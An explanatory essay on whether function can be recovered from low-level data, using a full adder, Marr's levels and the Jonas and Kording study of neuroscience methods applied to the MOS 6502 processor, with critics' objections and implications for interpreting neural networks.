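# Recovering function from low-level data: precedents from neuroscience and what they imply for interpreting neural networks

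## What it means to recover function from low-level data

Recovering function from low-level data means trying to work out what a system computes by examining its parts. The system may be a brain, a computer chip or an artificial neural network. Low-level data record the system's parts, their connections and their activity, but not what the system computes. A functional description describes that computation in terms of tasks, variables and operations. Engineers use the term "reverse engineering" for deriving such a description from low-level data.

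Neuroscience now has a great deal of low-level data. Anatomists have mapped the wiring of a whole animal, the worm *C. elegans*. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied the methods of neuroscience to a known chip, describes a field that reconstructs connections, records activity and simulates tissue at unprecedented scales. If this work were finished, and someone knew every part, connection and state of a system, would they know what it computes?

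Much of the disagreement about whether function can be recovered from low-level data comes from what people mean by knowing what a system computes. A system's wiring, together with the rules its parts follow, determines its output for every input, so in some sense the data already contain the answer. Yet nobody can read a function off a list of ten thousand connections. A very small machine is enough to show how the meanings differ.

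### Neurons, networks and the records they yield

A neuron is a cell that signals by changes in voltage. It receives input from other neurons at synapses, junctions where one cell typically releases a chemical that pushes the next cell's voltage up or down. Many neurons fire a spike when their voltage passes a threshold. A spike is an all-or-nothing pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels along the cell's fibre to its synapses with other cells. A connectome is a map of all the synaptic connections in a nervous system or part of one.

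Calcium enters a neuron when it fires. In calcium imaging, the experimenter gives the cells a molecule that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, then films them through a microscope. The film can cover hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, though the glow lags behind the voltage and tends to blur together spikes that occur close in time. To test what the neurons' activity causes, the experimenter can use optogenetic stimulation, which involves inserting a gene for a light-sensitive protein into chosen neurons and making them fire with a flash of light. Other light-sensitive proteins silence neurons.

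Artificial neural networks take their vocabulary from biology, but little of their design. Each unit takes the outputs x₁, x₂, … of other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a simple fixed function f to the total. The result, f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), is the unit's activation. Activations change with every input, while weights normally stay fixed after training, the procedure that adjusts them a little at a time until the network does well on examples. Weights roughly correspond to synapses, and activations to neural activity. One important difference is that a network's weights and layout determine everything it will compute, whereas a connectome usually does not specify how strongly each synapse acts, or often even whether it excites or inhibits.

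### One adder at three levels

The usual scheme for organizing knowledge about such systems comes from a 1982 book by David Marr, a British vision scientist. The entry on levels of analysis in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives his three levels. The task level (Marr's "computational theory") covers what the system computes and why. The algorithm level covers how the system represents its input and output, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

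The "why" is easy to overlook. Marr's example was a shop's cash register, which adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what people expect of a bill. The order of the goods should not change the total, two piles paid for separately should cost the same as one big pile, and an item bought and returned should cost nothing. These expectations determine that the operation should be addition, and inspecting the register's wheels would not reveal them. According to the OECS, Marr intended his scheme as a response to the purely bottom-up vision research of his day. Bottom-up analysis here means inferring a functional description from low-level data without starting from a theory of the task.

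A one-bit full adder is small enough to follow through all three levels. Jonas and Kording also work down level by level, from a processor's arithmetic unit to an adder, gates, transistors and silicon, to show what a satisfying account of a chip looks like.

To add two binary numbers by hand, you work column by column from the right, adding three bits in each column: one from each number (A and B) and the carry from the previous column (carry-in). A full adder does this for one column. It counts how many of its three inputs are 1 and outputs the count as a two-digit binary number, so that 2 × carry-out + sum = A + B + carry-in. This is useful because a row of full adders, each passing its carry to the next, can add numbers of any length.

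| A | B | Carry-in | How many 1s | Carry-out | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Two formulas give the same table:

sum = A xor B xor carry-in

carry-out = majority(A, B, carry-in)

Xor (exclusive or) outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Majority outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

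Two algorithms can satisfy the same formulas for the sum and carry-out but compute different intermediate quantities. A common algorithm uses five gates. It first adds A and B, using an XOR gate for a provisional sum and an AND gate for a provisional carry. A second pair of gates adds the carry-in to the provisional sum, and an OR gate combines the two provisional carries. Another algorithm computes the carry-out first and uses it to find the sum. *High Speed Multiple Valued Logic Full Adder* (2011) describes a design in which a majority-type gate computes the carry-out and a five-input majority-type gate then computes the sum. This works if the five inputs are A, B, the carry-in, and the inverted carry-out counted twice. If one of the adder's inputs is 1, the carry-out is 0 and its inverse adds two more 1s, so three of the five inputs are 1 and the sum is 1. If two of the adder's inputs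 are 1, the carry-out is 1 and its inverse adds no 1s, so only two of the five are 1 and the sum is 0.

The gates are made of transistors. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and nine NAND gates are enough to build a full adder. In CMOS, the standard technology for chips, a NAND gate takes four transistors, each a voltage-controlled switch. Two are connected in parallel between the output and the power supply, and each conducts when its input is low. The other two are connected in series between the output and ground, and each conducts when its input is high. The series pair therefore pulls the output to 0 only when both inputs are high.

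Nine such gates need 36 transistors, but designers have built full adders with far fewer. *Single bit full adder design using 8 transistors* (2012) reviews designs with 28, 20, 16 and 10 transistors before presenting one with 8. *Solid-state transcapacitor, a new gain element for logic, memory and interconnects* (2026) uses no transistors and makes a full adder from three majority gates in another kind of device. All of these adders have the same truth table, but an engineer would not treat them as interchangeable. *High Speed Multiple Valued Logic Full Adder* notes that one ten-transistor design does not reach the full output voltage and drives the stages after it poorly. Explaining that kind of failure requires examining the implementation.

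In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), Marr and Poggio distinguished four levels because they separated mechanisms from the hardware that realises them, much as one might separate gates from transistors. They called the levels "nearly independent". The adder supports this going down the levels, since the task doesn't determine the algorithm, nor the algorithm the parts.

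Going up from low-level data to function has its own difficulty, because the data don't specify what the signals represent. Suppose an investigator has the adder's netlist, which lists its transistors and the wires that join them, and a record of every voltage, but doesn't know whether a high voltage stands for 1 or 0. If high stands for 1, the four-transistor gate is a NAND gate, but if high stands for 0, the same four transistors form a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. The adder as a whole adds under either convention, because inverting all three of its inputs inverts both of its outputs. Even so, the investigator has to assume that voltages stand for digits and that two of the wires together represent one number.

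Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, distinguishes functional analysis, which breaks a capacity into simpler capacities, from structural analysis, which breaks a system into physical components, and warns that there is no reason to expect a one-to-one match between them. In the majority-gate adder, for example, ablation, the removal or silencing of a part to see what then fails, would give a muddled picture of the first gate. Holding the inverted carry at 0 makes the carry-out wrong in four of the eight rows and the sum wrong in three. An experimenter who measured only the sum could reasonably label the gate part of a "sum circuit", though it computes the carry.

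### Five things people call understanding

The weakest demand is to predict activity, which means stating what each part will do given the input. A different demand is to reproduce behaviour by building something whose outputs match the system's, even if its internal workings differ. For example, a memory chip that stores the eight rows of the full adder's truth table behaves just as the adder does, but it has no xor or majority step.

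Being able to control or repair a system is a more practical test of understanding it. Jonas and Kording take this test from Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. In Brown's (2014) retelling, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, the engineer traces the components and draws the circuit diagram, while the biologist collects a hundred radios, removes one transistor from each and notes whether they buzz. In Brown's account, the engineer understands the radio once the diagram is complete. That seems to credit the diagram with too much, since the engineer also has years of experience with what such circuits are for. Repair and control are also possible without understanding. A technician with a box of spare adders can swap them in until the totals are right, and someone who finds that grounding A and B keeps the carry-out at 0 can control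 the carry without knowing what a carry is.

Replacing a part requires more, because the substitute must be built from a description rather than taken from existing spares. Jonas and Kording say that one understands a brain region when one can describe its inputs, transformation and outputs so accurately that a synthetic component could replace it. Some neuroengineers are pursuing this for sensory and memory systems. For the adder, the eight rows plus the right voltages and timing would be a sufficient description, and the memory chip would qualify as a replacement.

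The most demanding sense is finding a short description that generalises, such as "the outputs give the sum of the inputs". A larger device shows how this differs from prediction. Chaining 32 full adders of 28 transistors each makes a 32-bit adder with 896 transistors and 65 input bits, which can take about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ different inputs. Anyone with the netlist and the switching rule of a transistor can simulate the adder and perfectly predict the voltage on every wire for any of those inputs, without knowing that it adds. The simulation covers only this device, whereas the short description also covers a 64-bit adder and an adder made of majority gates. The description is also needed to identify mistakes, because a simulation of a chip with a broken transistor reproduces the wrong totals exactly, and only someone who knows that the chip should add can tell that they are wrong.

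*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws the same contrast for artificial networks. A trace of every operation a network performs on an input amounts to a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for that input. Such a trace always exists, but it is usually long and unilluminating.

A model fitted to recordings is less reliable than a simulation of the netlist because it depends on which inputs were recorded. If the carry-in was 0 throughout, the recorded sum is A xor B and the carry-out is A and B. This short description fits every observation but fails the first time a carry arrives. A cause can also be uncorrelated with its effect. Over the eight rows of the truth table, the sum is 1 half the time whether A is 0 or 1, even though flipping A flips the sum in every row.

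A short description may not always exist. The adder has one because somebody designed it to add. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, allow that the brain may have none under any realistic assumption. They observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and they suggest describing learned systems by their rules of development and learning, which may be far simpler than the resulting connections. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) points out that what a network learns also depends on its training data, so a description by learning rule may have to include all the training images. Such a description would also leave out which computation the finished network performs, which is what one wanted to know about the adder.

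*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate the internal operations of a language model, a network trained to predict text, to a degree that no brain permits. But training sets the model's weights, and no engineer writes down what they compute. Unlike a chip, a trained network therefore usually comes without ground truth, a correct functional description known independently of the method under test. Mechanistic interpretability is the research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on the traffic between neuroscience and machine learning, lists alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend), safety and debugging among the motives for such causal explanation. These concerns extend to inputs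 that nobody has tested. A developer can run the network to see what it does with any given input, but predicting what it will do with untested ones requires a description that is much shorter than the list of possible inputs and still true of the network.

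## Neuroscience methods applied to a known microprocessor

There is no ground truth for how a brain or a trained network works, so a neuroscientist who infers a function from recordings can usually check the inference only against more experiments of the same kind. Neuroscientists can test their methods by applying them to a machine that engineers designed and understand, and comparing the results with what the engineers know.

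### The broken radio

Lazebnik (2002) proposed such a test as satire in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, and was puzzled that biologists seemed to understand their subjects less as they gathered more facts. They had published more than 23,000 papers on a single protein, p53, yet its function seemed only to become more mysterious. His mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. He therefore imagined biologists repairing an old transistor radio with about a hundred components, which he thought comparable to the number of molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway.

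Lazebnik's biologists know only that the box should play music. They sort its parts into families by shape and colour, then remove parts one at a time, or shoot radios with metal particles and study the ones that malfunction. One biologist finds that the music stops without a certain wire, which leads to a long extendable object that they name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then shows that the radio can play without this object but needs a different one, made of graphite. The dispute ends when a third researcher discovers a switch that determines which of the two objects the radio needs. Lazebnik doesn't identify these parts, but they are presumably two aerials for different wavebands and the switch between them. The biologists make all these observations correctly without having the concept of a waveband.

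The biologists' catalogue of parts allows some repairs, such as replacing a burnt component with an intact one. But a radio may also fail because several adjustable components are out of tune, which neither the appearance of the parts nor their connections would show. Lazebnik thought an engineer would succeed because engineers have a standard, quantitative language. A circuit diagram gives the value of each component, so an engineer can calculate with it and recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device. Biologists' diagrams, by contrast, mostly put the protein of interest in the middle and connect it to everything else with arrows.

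Lazebnik's essay cannot show how real methods perform, because he decided what his biologists would find. Jonas and Kording ran neuroscience analyses on a real microprocessor design. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the circular problem they hoped to avoid. Researchers cannot tell whether data are worth collecting until they have a tested analysis, but they need the data to test it.

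### The chip and its correct description

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. Hobbyists had already recovered its netlist from physical chips. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) describe the process in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*. They photographed the surface of a chip, stripped it down to the silicon and photographed it again. They made a polygon model of every layer from the images, then used simple rules about which shapes overlap to identify the transistors and the wires between them. While doing this, they found and corrected 8 errors among more than 20,000 components. People drew the polygons by hand because, according to the project's FAQ, cleaning up the output of automatic tracing took longer.

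The netlist has 3,510 transistors that act as switches. Another 1,018 each hold a wire at high voltage unless something pulls it low. These did not show up in the images, so the team inferred them from the circuit. The simulator built on this netlist treats each transistor as a perfect switch, with no delay, resistance or leakage. It outputs the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. An experimenter can also alter any part of the simulation, and no neuroscientist has comparable access to a brain.

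Jonas and Kording used three games as behaviours, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick input, and they describe the recorded activity as only the games booting. They dropped a fourth game, *Asteroids*, because it did not reliably produce a picture. James (2014) explains in *Sim2600*, the notes that accompany the simulation software, that this is because the game waits for someone to press the console's Reset switch.

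Computer science students learn the correct functional description of the processor. It reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into control signals. These signals connect the right registers, which store eight bits each, to the arithmetic unit, and the result goes back to a register or to memory. The accumulator register holds the results of arithmetic, while the X, Y and S registers hold values such as counters and addresses. A few status bits record facts about recent results, such as whether an addition produced a carry. A clock signal sets the pace, and a read-write signal indicates whether the processor is reading memory or writing to it.

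### Sorting transistors by their wiring

Anatomists sort neurons into cell types partly by their connections, and Jonas and Kording had earlier written an algorithm to automate this. They applied it to the part of the chip that contains the X, Y and S registers. Each transistor has a gate and two other terminals, which the gate connects or disconnects. The algorithm took six tables of connections, one for each ordered pair of different terminals. It modeled the chance of a connection between two transistors as depending on their types and the distance between them, and searched for the assignment of types that best explained the wiring.

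The resulting groups correspond to differences in the transistors' roles. One contains the "clocked" transistors, which retain stored bits. Two others contain transistors with one terminal connected to ground. Most of these serve as inverters, which turn 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s. Another group controls whether the three registers take data from a shared set of wires or put data onto it.

This is a good result by the standards of cell-type research, but the chip physically has only one type of transistor. The groups reflect a mixture of local and wider circuitry, so an analyst would be wrong to take them for different kinds of device. The algorithm also doesn't name the groups. Jonas and Kording could call one group "clocked" because they already knew the chip. The output doesn't show that the region stores bytes, or what a program might do with them.

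Jonas and Kording complain that they know of no algorithm for getting from anatomy to function that goes much beyond sorting cells into types. They do not conclude that wiring diagrams are useless, and their own study depended on a simulation that required the netlist.

### Damaging one transistor at a time

Ablation seems more promising because it tests what a part causes. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of each game. When presenting the results, they write that they chose "a number of transistors", but when describing the procedure, they write that they perturbed every one.

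Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 had no effect on any game and 1,560 stopped all three, which leaves 385 that affected some games but not others. The detailed counts give 386, with 200 transistors that stopped two games and 186 that stopped one, so the published figures are off by one somewhere. By either count, about 11 percent of the transistors had a selective effect.

The transistors implement simple functions such as full adders, and none is specialised for a game. The 186 are nevertheless easy to misinterpret. If damage to a transistor stops *Donkey Kong* and leaves the other two games running, an investigator might call it a "Donkey Kong transistor", much as a neurologist might assign a faculty to a brain area whose loss abolishes it. Jonas and Kording give this label as an example of a grossly misleading inference.

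The adder from the previous section shows how a transistor can appear specialised. Suppose a damaged transistor makes the carry out of one column always 0. Programs that produce a carry in that column will get a wrong total and may crash, and other programs will run normally. If only *Donkey Kong* happens to produce that carry while starting up, the transistor will look specific to *Donkey Kong*, though a fourth game that needed the same carry would fail too. The experiment shows only that *Donkey Kong* depended on the transistor in that run. To infer the transistor's function, a researcher would need to know which operations the three games share and which they don't, but the lesions were supposed to supply that knowledge about the computation.

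The two large groups are no easier to interpret. A transistor whose loss changed nothing may still have an important function that the recorded runs never used. For instance, the 6502 has a special mode for decimal arithmetic, and damage to transistors used only in that mode would not affect a program that never enters it. The 1,560 transistors that every game needed may have been necessary only for starting up. According to James, the first visible pixels often appear only after the processor has run for about 10,000 half-cycles of its clock, by which time the program has cleared its memory. A lesion that interrupts this setup counts as the loss of the whole game. Conversely, the test misses a fault that would garble the picture or crash the game a second later.

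Jonas and Kording think the lesions could have been more informative with a better choice of behaviour. If the processor had repeated one mathematical operation at every step, the lesions would have shown which parts that operation needs. But they think neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that uses only one aspect of the brain. They also don't think a larger lesion would solve this. Removing the console's whole graphics chip would show roughly where graphics happen, but they regard knowing where something happens as only the first step towards knowing how.

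### Tuning, coordination and rhythm

For the next three analyses, Jonas and Kording left the chip intact and examined its activity. They counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike, and the resulting traces look much like recordings from neurons.

A tuning curve plots how strongly one unit responds as a stimulus or output variable changes. Many famous findings about the brain are tuning curves, such as those of neurons in the visual cortex that respond best to edges at one angle. For the chip, the variable was the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. Jonas and Kording used *Space Invaders*, which sampled the available brightness levels most evenly. For each transistor, they summed the spikes over the preceding 100 time steps and plotted the average against brightness. They then sorted the curves by eye into simple ones with a single peak and more complex ones.

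A few transistors were strongly tuned to the pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording present five, and they know from the design that none is directly related to brightness. The tuning probably comes from differences between stages of the game. If the program does one job while it draws a dark part of the screen and another while it draws a bright part, any transistor that the second job uses more often will appear tuned to bright pixels. The processor doesn't use the transistor to represent brightness, even though the tuning curve accurately summarizes the recording and someone could use it to guess the brightness from the transistor's activity. A neuron may likewise be tuned to a quantity because it computes that quantity, supplies an input to the computation or receives the result, and the tuning curve alone doesn't show which is true.

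Jonas and Kording also looked for coordination among many transistors. Using the first 100 milliseconds of *Space Invaders*, they picked 64 transistors at random from those with close to average activity. The pattern of which transistors spike at a given moment forms a 64-bit "spike word". Most pairs of transistors were barely correlated, yet the group as a whole was far from independent. The distribution of the number of spikes per word did not match the distribution from shuffled data, as it should have if the transistors were independent.

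The combination sounds paradoxical, but it follows from simple arithmetic. If N units each spike with probability p, and every pair has correlation r, the variance of the total count is

N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

With 64 units and a pairwise correlation of only 0.05, the bracket comes to 4.15, so the variance of the count is more than four times what it would be if the units were independent. The increase is large because the small contributions of all 2,016 pairs add up.

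Neuroscientists have reported the same pattern in populations of neurons, and many assume that it reveals something about how the neurons interact. The chip's statistics look much the same, even though its interactions are very simple. The pattern shows that the parts' activity is not statistically independent, but many arrangements could produce it, including a shared clock that makes otherwise unrelated parts switch at the same time.

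The third analysis deliberately blurs the chip's activity to imitate recordings that combine signals from many brain cells. An electrode in brain tissue picks up a local field potential, a slow voltage to which many nearby cells contribute, and brain scanners also average over large numbers of cells. Jonas and Kording added up the transistor switching around several points on the chip during *Donkey Kong*, giving less weight to transistors farther away, and smoothed the result over time. They then measured how much of each signal's variation occurred at each frequency.

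The regional signals looked quite like brain signals. Their power fell off with frequency roughly as a power law, and different regions had their own "rhythms". In brains, many researchers take such a power law as a strong sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system tunes itself to the border between order and disorder. Others have suggested that regional rhythms are a clue to how brain areas communicate. Neither interpretation fits the chip. Its rhythms may reflect real repetition in what the processor is doing, but their particular frequencies and locations are by-products of the computation, and we can learn little from them about the flow of information. Jonas and Kording had wrongly expected the chip's activity to concentrate at far fewer frequencies, despite having only one kind of element to consider, a nearly perfect record and a good knowledge of the design.

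### Granger causality between modules

Field signals from several regions invite the question of which region influences which. A common tool for this is Granger causality, which defines influence as an improvement in prediction. To test whether region X influences region Y, an analyst fits two regressions. The first predicts Y from its own past:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₚY(t−p) + e(t)

The second adds the past of X:

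Y(t) = c₁Y(t−1) + … + cₚY(t−p) + b₁X(t−1) + … + bₚX(t−p) + u(t)

Here e and u are the prediction errors, and p is the number of past steps that the model includes. The usual measure of influence is

F = ln [variance of e / variance of u]

F is zero when X's past does not improve the prediction of Y, and it grows as the prediction improves. Conditional Granger causality, the version that Jonas and Kording used, includes the past of the other recorded regions in both regressions. If a recorded region Z drives both X and Y, its past is already in the first regression, so the method should no longer attribute Z's effect on Y to X.

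They recorded from five sites: two parts of the decoder, the status bits, some of the registers and the accumulator. For each game, they divided the signals into 100 one-millisecond stretches and fitted models with 1 to 31 past steps. They chose 20 steps because a standard score that penalises extra terms levelled off there. Several of the inferred influences are real.

| Result of the analysis | In the chip |
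|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits | True |
| The decoder influences the registers | True, since its control signals operate them |
| The registers influence the accumulator | True |
| The two parts of the decoder influence each other (*Donkey Kong*) | False: they work independently |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers (*Pitfall*) | False: it does |

The false connection inside the decoder is an error one would expect from a hidden common cause. If an instruction affects one part of the decoder slightly earlier than another, the first part's past activity will help predict the second part's future activity even though no signal passes between them. Conditioning on the other sites does not help unless one of them carries the instruction. The connection in *Pitfall* may have been missed because the game seldom copies the accumulator to another register while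 starting up, which would leave few examples in the recording.

Nothing in these five results would have shown an analyst without design documents that the last two were wrong. Even a complete and correct set of arrows would not describe the processor's function, because "the registers influence the accumulator" is true whether the processor adds the two values, compares them or copies one to the other.

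In his slides for *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, a talk on the study, Kording listed what each method would need to work on the chip. Lesions would need targeted instructions instead of whole games, and tuning curves would need many programs to relate activity to instructions. He wrote "No idea!" for spike words, field potentials and Granger causality.

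### Six components for 3,510 transistors

The last analysis used every transistor at once. Recordings from thousands of units are hard to take in, so neuroscientists often look for a few underlying signals that account for most of the activity. Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorisation. Arrange the recording as a table X with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment. The method looks for two smaller tables W and H such that

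X ≈ WH, with no negative entries in W or H

and chooses them to minimise the sum of the squared differences between X and WH. For transistor i at time t, with six components, this means

X(i,t) ≈ W(i,1)H(1,t) + W(i,2)H(2,t) + … + W(i,6)H(6,t)

Each row of H is a signal that rises and falls over time, and W gives how strongly each transistor follows each signal. Because no entry is negative, components cannot cancel one another, which tends to make them easier to interpret as parts of a whole. W and H compress the 351 million entries of X, which covers 3,510 transistors over the first 100,000 time steps, into about 621,000.

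The method does not determine how many components to use, so Jonas and Kording tried different numbers and chose six because that gave the most interpretable results. They then correlated each component from the *Space Invaders* recording with 25 signals whose purpose they knew from the design. One component closely followed the processor's clock. Another followed a second clock signal that is high when the first is low, as expected from the 6502's two-phase clock. A third followed the read-write signal.

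These are correct discoveries, made from activity alone, and they are probably the methods' best result on the chip. A neuroscientist who found components that matched variables of interest would usually take this as evidence that the brain "cares about" those variables, and here the processor does depend on them. The value of the discoveries is less clear, because timing and memory traffic affect the whole chip. In an earlier version of the paper, Jonas and Kording remarked that cruder recordings could probably have revealed them too. The matching also relied on a list of 25 signals with known meanings. Without it, an analyst would have had to guess from six unlabeled traces that one was a clock and another separated reading from writing.

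The factorisation is also limited because it describes each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of shared signals. Suppose that two of these signals are the adder's inputs, A and B, and that the carry-in is 0. The sum output is then A xor B. Both weights must be 1 for the weighted sum to equal 1 when only A or only B is on. But the weighted sum is then 2 when both are on, whereas the adder outputs 0. The method can fit the sum output by giving it its own component, but that loses the output's relation to A and B, which is what one wanted to find. Jonas and Kording say more generally that transistors, like neurons, depend on one another in nonlinear ways that a linear method misses. They add that a method suited to the chip would have to look for a hierarchy of functions, and that a recording of three games starting up omits many aspects of computation.

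### The authors' conclusion

Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods reveal interesting structure but do not meaningfully describe how the processor organises its computation. They saw this as a challenge to the common assumption that neuroscience is mainly short of data. They had all the data they needed about a system much simpler than a brain, yet the standard analyses did not produce the explanation that an engineering student could give.

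Jonas and Kording acknowledged that they had tested only the "naïve use" of classic methods, the kind that graduate students learn, and that newer methods might do better. They also warned against generalising from processors to brains, because neurons are analogue, slow and massively parallel, each has far more inputs than a transistor, and evolution works differently from a small team of chip designers. Still, they saw little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on a brain. The chip should have been easier to analyse because it has only one type of transistor, has no noise and can be manipulated in any way. Critics have questioned how widely this argument applies.

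Jonas and Kording thought neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches they were using at the time. They recommended checking whether new methods recover known answers on the processor before trusting those methods on a brain. They also said it would have helped to have experiments that isolate one computation, control over the exact code that runs during a lesion, and methods that search for hierarchy or compare several processors. The most obvious help they named was better theory. If they had known that a microprocessor contains adders, they could have looked for one. An investigator who understood binary encoding could isolate a small region, set its inputs, read its outputs and check whether they form sums. This search might well succeed, but it is not bottom-up analysis because it begins with a theory of the task.

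## How far the microprocessor result reaches

Jonas recalled in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* that when he presented the microprocessor study at an MIT workshop, some listeners said they had had the same idea ten years earlier, and others said he was attacking a straw man. Some readers took the study to show that standard analyses of neural data are unreliable, while others concluded that low-level data cannot reveal function at all. The critics' objections mostly concern the first claim. A more serious problem for the second is that chip engineers regularly recover function from low-level data.

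### A chip is unlike a brain

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". A brain can respond differently to the same situation, whereas a computer should respond the same way every time. A brain also has redundant circuits that take over when others fail, and its connections change as it learns. In *Through a glass, darkly* (2017), The Economist's article on the study, machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux said that the 6502 processes information sequentially, while a brain performs many computations at once.

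Most of these differences make the brain harder to analyse than the chip, so they are not a reason to discount a method's failure on the chip. Redundancy, for example, hides what a part does, because removing the part may change nothing. In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), a public question session on Reddit, Jonas called plasticity and the recovery of function the biggest problem for lesion studies in complex animals.

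Varoquaux's point about sequential processing is a bigger problem for the study. The chip's shared clock makes unrelated parts switch together, so analyzing correlations may work less well on the chip than in tissue where many processes run separately. Jonas and Kording reply that brains have prominent oscillations, which may also act as clocks, but neither side measured how much shared timing affects the analysis.

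Varoquaux also pointed out that neuroscientists understand parts of the visual system reasonably well, including how it categorises lines and shapes. Jonas agreed, and compared brain data to the output of the Human Genome Project, which proved useful but did not bring the immediate leap in understanding its promoters had hoped for.

A more radical objection is that the brain may not be a computer at all. *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), a blog post on the study, raises this possibility and cites Robert Epstein, who argues that brains do not process information or store memories. If Epstein is right, the methods have no computation to find, which would be a more serious problem than any the chip study revealed. *Testing our tools* (2016), a post on a linguistics blog, draws nearly the opposite lesson. It argues that because a digital chip produces recordings that look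 like a brain's, such recordings cannot show that brains work differently from digital computers. That is correct, but they cannot show that the two work alike either.

### What the lesions could have shown

Sejnowski also objects that many programs can run on one chip, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". Benster raises a similar doubt about the lesion experiment in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*. The chip's designers did not assign any transistor to a particular program, so nobody should expect to find one that only *Donkey Kong* uses.

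Jonas and Kording agree that the chip has no transistors specific to one game, and their complaint was that the lesions seemed to reveal some anyway. But the objection limits what their result implies for brains. Every apparent discovery of a game-specific transistor in the chip is false, whereas a nervous system may have neurons that serve one behaviour, in which case some apparent discoveries of them will be true.

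A rough calculation shows how much this matters. On the chip, 186 of the 3,510 transistors, or 5.3 percent, stopped exactly one game. Suppose that neurons without a special role appear specialised equally often, and that lesions always detect the neurons that really are specialised. If 20 percent of the neurons are specialised, the share of apparent discoveries that are true is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.053) ≈ 83 percent

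If only 1 percent are specialised, the share falls to about 16 percent. The chip result therefore shows that a selective lesion effect is not enough to establish specialisation, but it does not show how often that inference fails in animals. Jonas and Kording note that losing a single neuron can markedly change the behaviour of a worm or a fly.

Critics can also object that three games starting up are a poor set of behaviours to study. In the Reddit session, a questioner pointed out that a primate researcher can check whether a lesion impairs reaching but not grasping. Jonas answered that a processor can in principle run any program, although this one was small and had a limited range of behaviours. His answer partly supports the objection, because an experimenter who can run other programs could choose more informative ones.

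For instance, one program could repeatedly add pairs of numbers, while another repeatedly applied a bitwise AND to the same pairs. Both would fetch instructions, read memory and write to the accumulator. If disabling a transistor broke only the addition program, that transistor would probably belong to the adder or to the circuitry that decodes the add instruction. This comparison would be much more informative than the games, but it requires a list of the chip's instructions and the correct result of each, and experimenters have no such list for an animal.

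Lesions can be hard to interpret even when the behaviour is well chosen. Benster describes an experiment in which Vladimirov and colleagues imaged nearly all the neurons of a larval zebrafish. They moved stripes beneath the fish so that it swam as if to hold its place in a current, then used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons with similar tuning. Some lesions weakened swimming, as expected. But after the researchers destroyed an area thought to be important for swimming and posture, the fish swam more often.

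### Methods without hypotheses

Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure to deduce how a chip works does not mean that a whole field with decades of specialised tools and theories will fail. He compared neuroscience to astronomy before Kepler, when astronomers had catalogued the planets' motions but could not explain them. Kepler found laws that described the motions, and Newton explained them with concepts such as force and gravity. Another critic told Jonas that the paper showed only that he was a bad experimentalist. Jonas also noticed that many colleagues accepted his criticism of every method except their own.

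Lewicki's objection is sound, and Jonas and Kording accept much of it. Jonas said in the Reddit session that collecting all the data and hoping algorithms will make sense of it "seems doomed to failure". He still thought connectomes were very important. He suggested that researchers have decades of theories about early sensory and motor systems and may just need the anatomy to pick the right one.

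It is easier to use a wiring diagram to choose among theories than to produce one, but someone has to supply the candidates. Jonas and Kording think they could test the right structure fairly easily if they had a way to hypothesise it. They worry that the set of possible models of the brain is so large that guessing and testing may never converge unless the brain is simple. Chip engineers have a good supply of candidates, and their work shows how much that helps.

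### How engineers recover function from a netlist

Companies reverse engineer chips to investigate copying, find counterfeits and check for malicious circuits. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2019) reviews the methods. The analyst starts with a netlist of logic gates that has no names, module boundaries or module hierarchy. Fyrbiak and colleagues nevertheless write that with sufficient resources reverse engineering "will always succeed", and that the open question is how many resources it takes. They don't demonstrate this, but they can point to published techniques for many parts of the job.

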